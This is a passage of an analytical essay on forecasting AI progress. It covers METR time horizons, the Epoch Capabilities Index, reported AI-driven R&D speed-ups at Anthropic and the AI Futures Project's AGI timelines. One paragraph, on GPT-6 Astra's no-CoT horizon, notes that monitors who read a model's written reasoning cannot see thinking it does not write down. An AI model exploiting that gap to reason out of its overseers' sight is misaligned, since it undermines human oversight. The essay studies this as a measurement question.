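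Errors that affect all models equally don't change the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger programmers. The long tasks would then take an ordinary professional longer than their recorded times suggest, and the horizon would have grown faster than it appears.

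Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from data how difficulty relates to time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, and rises nearly in a straight line elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

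This weakens some of the evidence for acceleration. By Lee's figures, the best models' horizon rose from four minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, mostly across the easy stretch. But it kept growing after that, from about three hours in August 2025 to 12 in February 2026, which is two doublings in six months. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon was really eight hours, the doubling time over that period was little more than four months.

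### Would a stricter success rate change the picture?

A common objection to the 50% horizon is that it makes AI look more capable than it is, since an employee who failed half of all assignments would not last long. The curve for Opus 4.6 seems to support this, as the horizon falls from 12 hours at 50% success to 1.2 hours at 80%.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons show very similar trends, and that it expects the same at higher success rates. If the slope β stays the same from model to model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. Requiring more reliability then delays each milestone without changing the growth rate. At a doubling time of 131 days, a tenfold reduction in the horizon means a delay of about 14 months. Measured horizons roughly fit this pattern, since Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 1.2 hours is close to the one-hour 50% horizon METR measured for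 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model about a year older.

Part of the tenfold gap is also an artefact of the errors described above, which mostly push the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down. After METR's noise correction, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. This sixfold gap amounts to a delay of 11 months.

Perfect reliability is not a fair standard either, because people fail too. METR's note mentions research suggesting that people get even trivial tasks wrong once in every 100 or 200 attempts, so a person's 99% horizon might also be very short. METR also averages only the successful human times, which leaves out the professionals who gave up or got the task wrong. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these failed attempts raises the AI horizons by 28% to 47%.

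Still, METR's reply is an extrapolation. METR has good evidence at an 80% success rate but none at 99%, which some jobs require. The curve also can't be used to work out how often an agent goes wrong per hour of work, because that calculation assumes that the first hour of a 12-hour task is like a one-hour task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tested a similar assumption with two open models on a controlled task and found that it failed. The test was much simpler than real agent work, but the result is a reason not to use a time horizon to forecast how long an agent can run before its first serious mistake.

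Naam (2026) poses a harder challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A difference in success thresholds can't explain this gap, because both sides use 80%. Naam attributes it to the messiness of real work.

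A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 22 months at 131 days each. If the factor were constant, it would add a fixed delay to the one for reliability. But Naam reports that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continues, METR's trend will become a poor guide to real work at any success rate. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle this, and Naam's comparison relies on extrapolated estimates rather than METR measurements.

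### When no hard tasks remain

Saturation, which makes scores on an ordinary suite bunch together, widens the confidence interval of a time horizon. Estimating the 50% point requires tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves. As the failures disappear, the results become compatible with longer horizons, and the upper end of the interval rises sharply.

METR released the expanded suite in January 2026, and its *february 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as "nearly saturated". METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to eight hours or 20. METR later corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task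 suite". Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, gives the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55.

Five tasks are too few to distinguish well between time horizons. Suppose each takes a person 20 hours, and β is 0.6. An AI with a 12-hour horizon should solve 42% of them, or about two, while an AI with a 60-hour horizon should solve 66%, or about three. If an AI solves three, the likelihood ratio in favour of the longer horizon is only about 1.3. Tasks of eight to 16 hours add some information, but most of their lengths are estimates too.

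Once the tasks are saturated, forecasters can no longer tell whether progress is accelerating, because a real jump and a lucky result on one or two tasks look the same. The record doubled within two months, from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, and that might have been either. Forecasters also can no longer use the results to set an upper limit on what AI can do, only a lower one. While every model still failed the day-long tasks, they could say with some confidence that AI couldn't yet do a week's work by itself.

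AI developers also depend on upper bounds, since they justify releasing a model partly by showing what it can't do. Opus 4.6 scored too high on several of Anthropic's own tests for them to show such limits. To decide whether the model could replace an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to ask 16 of its researchers, who said it could not.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much a time horizon estimate can depend on assumptions. It estimates a separate kind of time horizon, the length of task a model can do when it must answer at once, without writing out its reasoning. This matters for safety because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning can't see thinking that it doesn't write down. The estimate uses 37 benchmarks, most of them with very short answers, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them.

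On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the fitted curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no usable upper limit. The post calls this far too high, since Astra still failed most of the sudoku and other number puzzles, which take people only minutes. Adding ten invented harder benchmarks, with tasks of two to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would score 0% on all of them lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. With one invented benchmark of 32-hour tasks, the median estimate was 1.6 hours, and with 20 invented benchmarks starting at one hour, it was 13 minutes.

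The authors judge that the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. They may well be right, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics problems alone. But the authors' range depends mostly on the invented zeros. One commenter objected that the fitted curve had not predicted such failures, so the zeros had to come from some other evidence. The evidence that Astra improved on earlier models is stronger. It did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and it scored 55% on ARC-AGI-2 without written reasoning, up from 1%.

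### The longer tasks of November 2026

Hard real-world tasks are better than invented ones, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Few programmers can take a month away from their jobs, and Lee doubted in April that METR could find enough who could.

METR nevertheless published an update with longer tasks on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold a year, the same pace as the forecast from early 2026, so the expected slowdown had not happened.

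The new result also tests two other forecasts. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By March, when Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, she already thought this prediction was much too conservative. Astra, released in September, reached about 40 hours. Lee had extended the older trend, in which the horizon doubled every six or seven months, and expected week-long tasks in 2027. The new tasks differ from the old ones, so the comparison is rough, but both forecasts were too low because, like many FrontierMath forecasts, they relied too heavily on the slower growth of earlier years.

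METR also tested work that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move toward more creative tests and said the shortfall on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

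Task length doesn't explain these failures. Models that can finish a week of programming still grade philosophical arguments worse than people do, even though grading one takes a person less than a week. Longer horizons on checkable tasks therefore don't guarantee success on shorter tasks that require judgement. A forecaster would need to know how fast models improve on judgement tasks, and measuring that would require giving the same tasks to successive models.

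## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many benchmarks on one scale

METR's time horizon relies on one set of tasks from a few technical fields, and fewer of them remain hard as models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI, the institute behind FrontierMath, can add new ones as old ones saturate. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, and GPT-6 Astra had 166 shortly after its release in September 2026.

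### How overlapping results join two tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is the Rasch curve with a separate slope for each benchmark. METR's curve has the same shape, but METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, while Ho and colleagues infer it from the benchmark scores.

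They fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That covers only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Models scored on several benchmarks make it possible to put all the benchmarks on one scale.

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American school mathematics contest, and 19% on FrontierMath. Suppose that a hypothetical model A took only OTIS Mock AIME and scored 50%, while a hypothetical model B took only FrontierMath and scored 40%. The raw scores make A look better.

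1. Set the school contest's difficulty to 0 and assume that both slopes are 1. A model's ability is then its log-odds on the contest, which is 0 for A and ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27 for GPT-5 mini.
2. GPT-5 mini's log-odds on FrontierMath is ln(0.19/0.81) = −1.45. Its ability is the same on both tests, so FrontierMath's difficulty must be 1.27 + 1.45 = 2.72.
3. B's log-odds on FrontierMath is ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41, so its ability is 2.72 − 0.41 = 2.31.

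| Model | School contest | FrontierMath | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 6% (predicted) | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78% | 19% | 1.27 |
| B | 91% (predicted) | 40% | 2.31 |

B turns out to be much stronger than A, although no test compared them directly.

The assumed slope is the weak point of this calculation. If FrontierMath's slope were 0.5, its difficulty would be 4.17 and B's ability 3.36. B would still come first, but its lead over GPT-5 mini would double. Determining the slope would take a second shared model. If A were also tested on FrontierMath, a score of 6% would suggest a slope of 1, and 11% a slope of 0.5.

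Epoch AI now fits the equation with Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Claude Fable 5's estimate is 162, with a range of 159 to 166. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores near either end carry little information. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which nearly every model still scored close to zero.

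### What an ECI of 150 means

Ability and difficulty enter the equation only through the difference between them. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would therefore leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI had to choose a scale, and did so by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the scale has no natural zero, these values don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The scale also has no maximum and no point that marks AGI, so a forecaster who wants an AGI date from the ECI has to get the target level from somewhere else.

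According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability*, a forum post, objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This objection seems right, because one could stretch the top of the scale and bend the curves to match without changing any predicted score. Equal point gains therefore represent equal gains in capability only if the S-curve has the assumed shape.

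Ho and colleagues found that model ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85). When Epoch AI launched the index, five index points corresponded to roughly one doubling of that horizon.

The slopes help explain why the same general progress raises scores suddenly on some benchmarks and slowly on others. ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code, have the same estimated difficulty of about 145. A model needs to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI-1, but about 35 points on WeirdML. If the best models gain 14 points a year, that improvement takes about 11 months on ARC-AGI-1 and two and a half years on WeirdML.

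GPT-6 Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain in this way. Its ECI was only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, but it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with Sol's 7.8%. For four points to produce that gain, ARC-AGI-3 would need a slope of about 0.75, more than three times ARC-AGI-1's. Part of the gain could come from the way ARC-AGI-3 penalises extra moves. The rest suggests that Astra improved at something the index mostly doesn't measure.

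The index can also give too much weight to subjects that researchers test often. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. Abilities that nobody tests don't affect the index. For example, none of the 38 benchmarks seems to test memory over several days, so GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage in the AGI score doesn't lower its ECI.

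### One general factor, and "Claudiness"

Giving each model a single ability score makes sense only if scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham examined whether they do, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the one that accounts for the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

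The first component explained about half the variation. Science questions, programming, games and mathematics all had positive weights in it, mostly of similar size. When Burnham compared the components with those from random data of the same shape, the second component was borderline significant, and the others were about as small as noise would produce.

Models scored high on the second component if they were good at using computers and doing simulated office work but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham puzzled over this pattern until a colleague told him, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

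Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability affects performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. The benchmark data would look much the same in both worlds. He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic worked hard on coding agents and didn't get outstanding mathematics as a by-product.

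In the deep world, a high ECI is a reason to expect competence at untested work, which the progress reading depends on. In the contingent world, AI may still become very broad, but only as long as companies keep paying for each new skill. Burnham suggests testing an unusual ability that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

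The general factor may also arise partly because newer models are better at most things. Comparing models released within a few weeks of each other removes most of this effect, and their ranking then depends on the subject. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave Astra a score of 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software engineering, although its overall ECI was two points below Astra's.

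These differences are small compared with the roughly 40 points between Astra and the original GPT-4, so a single number is good enough for long-run trends. Some may also be shrinking. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that two recent Claude models had mathematics scores within one point of their general ECI, a smaller gap than for earlier Claude models.

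### The faster trend since 2024

Because the ECI covers several years, forecasters can use it to check whether AI progress has sped up. In an analysis of models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the record scores. In the best fit, growth rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5 in April 2024. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The fit used only 17 record-setting models, and Epoch AI didn't test whether smooth exponential growth would fit as well as a sudden bend.

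Ho and colleagues found a similar speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. They also ran their detection method on simulated data in which progress was steady, and it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only about 2.6.

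Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides better evidence, because it judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures. Three of the measures showed strong signs of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On these three, one line for reasoning models and another for all other models fit best. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others.

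The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This fits the narrow-skill reading, and the acceleration may be real without extending to work that is hard to check.

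The faster pace has been steady since then. By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the record was growing by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Using data from the day before Astra came out, it projected a record of about 165 for early September, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171. Astra scored 166. A forecaster who had extended the trend would have done much better than most of those who forecast FrontierMath scores.

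### Claude Mythos and what followed

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores. After two years of steady growth, Anthropic's index jumped in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, making about six months' worth of progress in three months.

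*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) explains why Wiblin didn't treat the jump as a lasting change. Anthropic released the next version about two months later, and progress over that period seemed to return to its earlier rate, even though staff were using Mythos heavily in their research. He thinks model size explains the jump better. Mythos was rumoured to have about five times as many parameters as earlier Claude Opus models, so Anthropic may have trained a model of that size ahead of schedule. If so, similar jumps should occur whenever a company trains a new largest model, with slower progress in between. Wiblin acknowledges that two data points can't settle this, and says another speed-up at Anthropic's next release would be a big deal.

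METR had more to go on. Its staff spent eleven weeks on an assessment at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

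| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it was very unsure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident the acceleration wasn't explained by faster growth in training compute. This counts against Wiblin's explanation, at least as a full account of the past year.

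Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's public and private statements also differed. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

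Epoch AI's public figures allow a rough check. The table below uses the highest ECI at three dates, first among Claude models and then among all models:

| Period | Best Claude model | Best model from any company |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 points a year | 15 points a year |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 points a year | 18 points a year |
| *Speed-up* | *1.7 times* | *1.2 times* |

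Each score is uncertain by a few points, so these rates are approximate, but they suggest that Anthropic sped up a great deal, partly because it was catching up. Its best model was three points behind GPT-5 in September 2025 and held the record in June 2026. METR offers two other possible reasons for the gap between its estimates of 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The smaller speed-up is the relevant one for forecasting when some company will reach AGI.

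Revenue figures can mislead in a similar way. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate increases.

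### Weak joints in the evidence

All these trends depend on combining measurements that different people made at different times. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public record couldn't support a forecast, so he audited the record instead. His audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026, which he chose because they were important or had the data he needed.

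Many forecasts predict a model's abilities from its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Estimating that relationship requires models for which both are known. Only seven of the 62 had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 models with downloadable weights had compute estimates, but none had a horizon. Most of the 27 closed models had a horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. The missing data are therefore concentrated among the strongest models, so forecasters can't treat the gaps as random.

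The second weak link is between the two versions of METR's task suite. Costa compared the seven systems in his record that METR had measured on both. On a logarithmic scale, the new horizons rose 1.206 times as fast as the old ones (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. This fits the steeper trend that METR found on its expanded tasks. With only seven shared systems, though, the size of the change is uncertain. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 shared systems to reliably detect a 10% difference in scale.

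Costa also found that 52 of the 71 main measurements in his record (73%) came from METR. These measurements share tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect all of them, and they aren't independent confirmations of a trend.

The ECI avoids some of these problems because it doesn't use training compute, and it estimates the relationship between benchmarks instead of assuming that they share a scale. But it needs enough models tested on more than one benchmark, as the example with GPT-5 mini shows. The notes on Anthropic's version of the index describe the overlap between its internal and public data as sparse. METR's comparison between Anthropic and other developers may depend on that overlap, so the 1.4 may be less reliable than the number of models behind it suggests.

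### Perplexity as a yardstick

Another way to measure progress is to leave out benchmark tasks and use perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

To calculate it, one shows the model a text piece by piece and records the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four words. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Unlike the ECI, perplexity has a fixed end point and doesn't depend on which subjects test makers prefer. But it varies with the text and with how each model divides text into pieces, so testers would have to agree on both.

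Perplexity would be a poor basis for a limit on AI capabilities, though. If AI companies agreed to keep their models' perplexity at or above a certain level, a company could comply by training a model to predict the chosen text badly while preserving its ability to write software.

A perplexity limit would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text. The highest ECI score began to rise more than twice as fast when reasoning models arrived, and developers train these models heavily with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the limit could miss much of the progress it was meant to control.

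## The AI Futures Model: turning measurements into a date

To get a date from METR's time horizon or the ECI, a forecaster has to choose the value that counts as arrival and assume how quickly AI will reach it. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, publishes both choices and has revised them several times.

The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over coding in early 2027, starts improving itself, and becomes superintelligent within about a year. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept the 2027 date because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because "it would be annoying to change". The median can be later than the most likely year because AI could arrive decades after that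 year but only a year or two before it.

### An automated coder is not yet AGI

The group's first major milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To meet this definition, AI working without human engineers has to outperform engineers working without AI.

An automated coder might be poor at everything except software. The group's closest equivalent to AGI is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a much higher standard than the well-educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. The group cares about automated coding mainly because it could speed up AI research and bring later milestones sooner.

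### From a time horizon to a date

*AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out the AI Futures Project's current approach. The original version started from METR's time horizon. The forecaster chose the horizon at which AI could take over coding, and the model estimated how much "effective compute" an AI would need to reach it and when a company would have that much. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm that halves the computing needed for a given ability doubles effective compute.

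A simplified calculation shows how the choices affect the date. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo put the required horizon at one year, at an 80% success rate, and the current doubling time at four months. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow about 1,670-fold, or 10.7 doublings.

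| Required horizon | Doubling time | Months from February 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Always 4 months | 43 | September 2029 |
| 3 years | Always 4 months | 49 | March 2030 |
| 1 year | Starts at 4 months, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 27 | May 2028 |
| 3 years | Starts at 4 months, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 29 | July 2028 |

The date depends far more on whether the trend steepens than on whether the target horizon is one year or three. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so even an extremely high target would delay the date by little more than a year.

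*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges both problems. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree strongly about how much the trend will steepen, which can lead to "vastly different predictions".

### Speed-up and revenue

In August 2026, the group therefore added two other measures. Its favourite is coding speed-up, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. This is closer to the outcome that matters than a test score is, but much harder to measure.

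A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the amount of help is the speed-up minus 1. The simple version of the method assumes that this quantity grows exponentially. If u is the speed-up now, U is the speed-up at which an automated coder arrives, and d is the doubling time, then

months to go = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. The help has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting in August 2026, that gives May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives these results:

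| Change | Months to go | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Speed-up now is 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Speed-up now is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Required speed-up is 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Help doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Help doubles every 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |

A poor estimate of the current speed-up has a fairly small effect on the forecast. Halving the amount of help adds only one doubling, or five months. An error in the doubling time matters more because it affects every doubling.

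Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported coding speed-up from AI rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain over working without AI therefore grew twelvefold, from 25% to 300%, doubling about every two months. But Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used a longer figure partly because two researchers he respects, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, thought growth was slower.

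The third method uses revenue. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and the method extends that relationship until revenue reaches a level the forecaster associates with an automated coder. The AI Futures Model uses a median growth rate of five- to sevenfold a year, on the expectation that growth will slow. At sixfold a year, a tenfold error in the required revenue would move the date by 15 months.

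Readers of the August post doubted that revenue tracks capability closely enough. In comments collected by AI Futures Project, they pointed out that companies can sell more of the same AI, that chip and cloud suppliers finance some of their customers' spending, and that competition can lower revenue even as models improve. The authors acknowledge that revenue depends on more than capability, and they give speed-up the most weight.

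### How the dates moved

The median forecasts of Kokotajlo and Lifland, who have worked on every version, moved later and then earlier:

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The first row is only roughly comparable with the rest. Kokotajlo's 2028 date was for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and Lifland's 2030 date was for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder.

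The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated.

By April, METR had published its expanded task set and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stays constant, his shorter estimate brings his date forward by 18 months, and the shorter required horizon brings it forward by another six. The group also cited the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion nine months after release.

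By August, both medians were about two years earlier than in December, but the gap between them had barely changed. Lifland and Kokotajlo saw the same evidence and used the same model, so their disagreement must come from other assumptions. Lifland moves his forecast later than the model's output to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He gave an 80% chance that an automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070. Kokotajlo's range ended in April 2030. Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029. All three forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible.

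The group also checks its dates by comparing the pace of real events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70–90%. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The August figure left out some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so the rise from 65% doesn't come entirely from faster progress. The average also mixes very different measures. The speed-up of AI research was far behind the others, partly because the estimate of its level at the start of the scenario had been lowered. Forecasters who think this speed-up is the best guide to coding automation should therefore be cautious about the average.

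Swings of this size support titotal, an early critic of the group, who wrote *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* and advised people to make plans that can survive extreme uncertainty about AI. AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". That is a fair defence of building a model, but it gives little reason to prefer one forecast year to the next.

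### Three methods with the same answer

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, speed-up and revenue "independently" gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident in that date.

The agreement seems weaker evidence than he suggests. Each method needs a target that nobody has observed, and the same person chose all three targets. His cut in the required horizon shows how a general impression of AI can become an input to the calculation. Someone who already expects an automated coder in 2028 may find a target plausible because it gives a date near 2028. The forecasters concede that they may have been subconsciously biased. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their estimates, though Lifland saw the output of the simple speed-up model before setting his. In the full model, the three methods also share assumptions about computing power and how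 AI speeds up research. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set each target without seeing the others' results.

The data on speed-up are also poor. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was an underestimate because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4x in April 2026. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x is a judgement between these figures.

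He and his co-authors argue that even if staff exaggerate, the growth rate is still informative unless the exaggeration is growing too. That is right, and even moderate growth in exaggeration would matter little. If staff overstated the amount of help twice as much at the end of the seven months as at the start, the corrected doubling time would rise from 3.5 months to nearly five, which is what Kokotajlo assumed anyway.

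A reader raised the more basic objection that a large speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without people. Suppose AI does a share f of the coding and people do the rest at their old speed. If the AI's share takes no human time, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f). A speed-up of 2x then means AI does half the work, and 20x means it does 95%. Even at 20x, a company that fires its coders can't finish its projects if the remaining 5% requires people.

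Someone replied in the same discussion that AI would take over more and more of the work until it could do everything, so speed-up is a reasonable proxy for how close AI is to that point. The proxy works if the remaining tasks are harder versions of the ones AI already does, but less well if they are a different kind of task, such as deciding what the software should do. The reader suggested testing this more directly by looking for small companies that ship software even though nobody there has coding experience.

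### The November surprise

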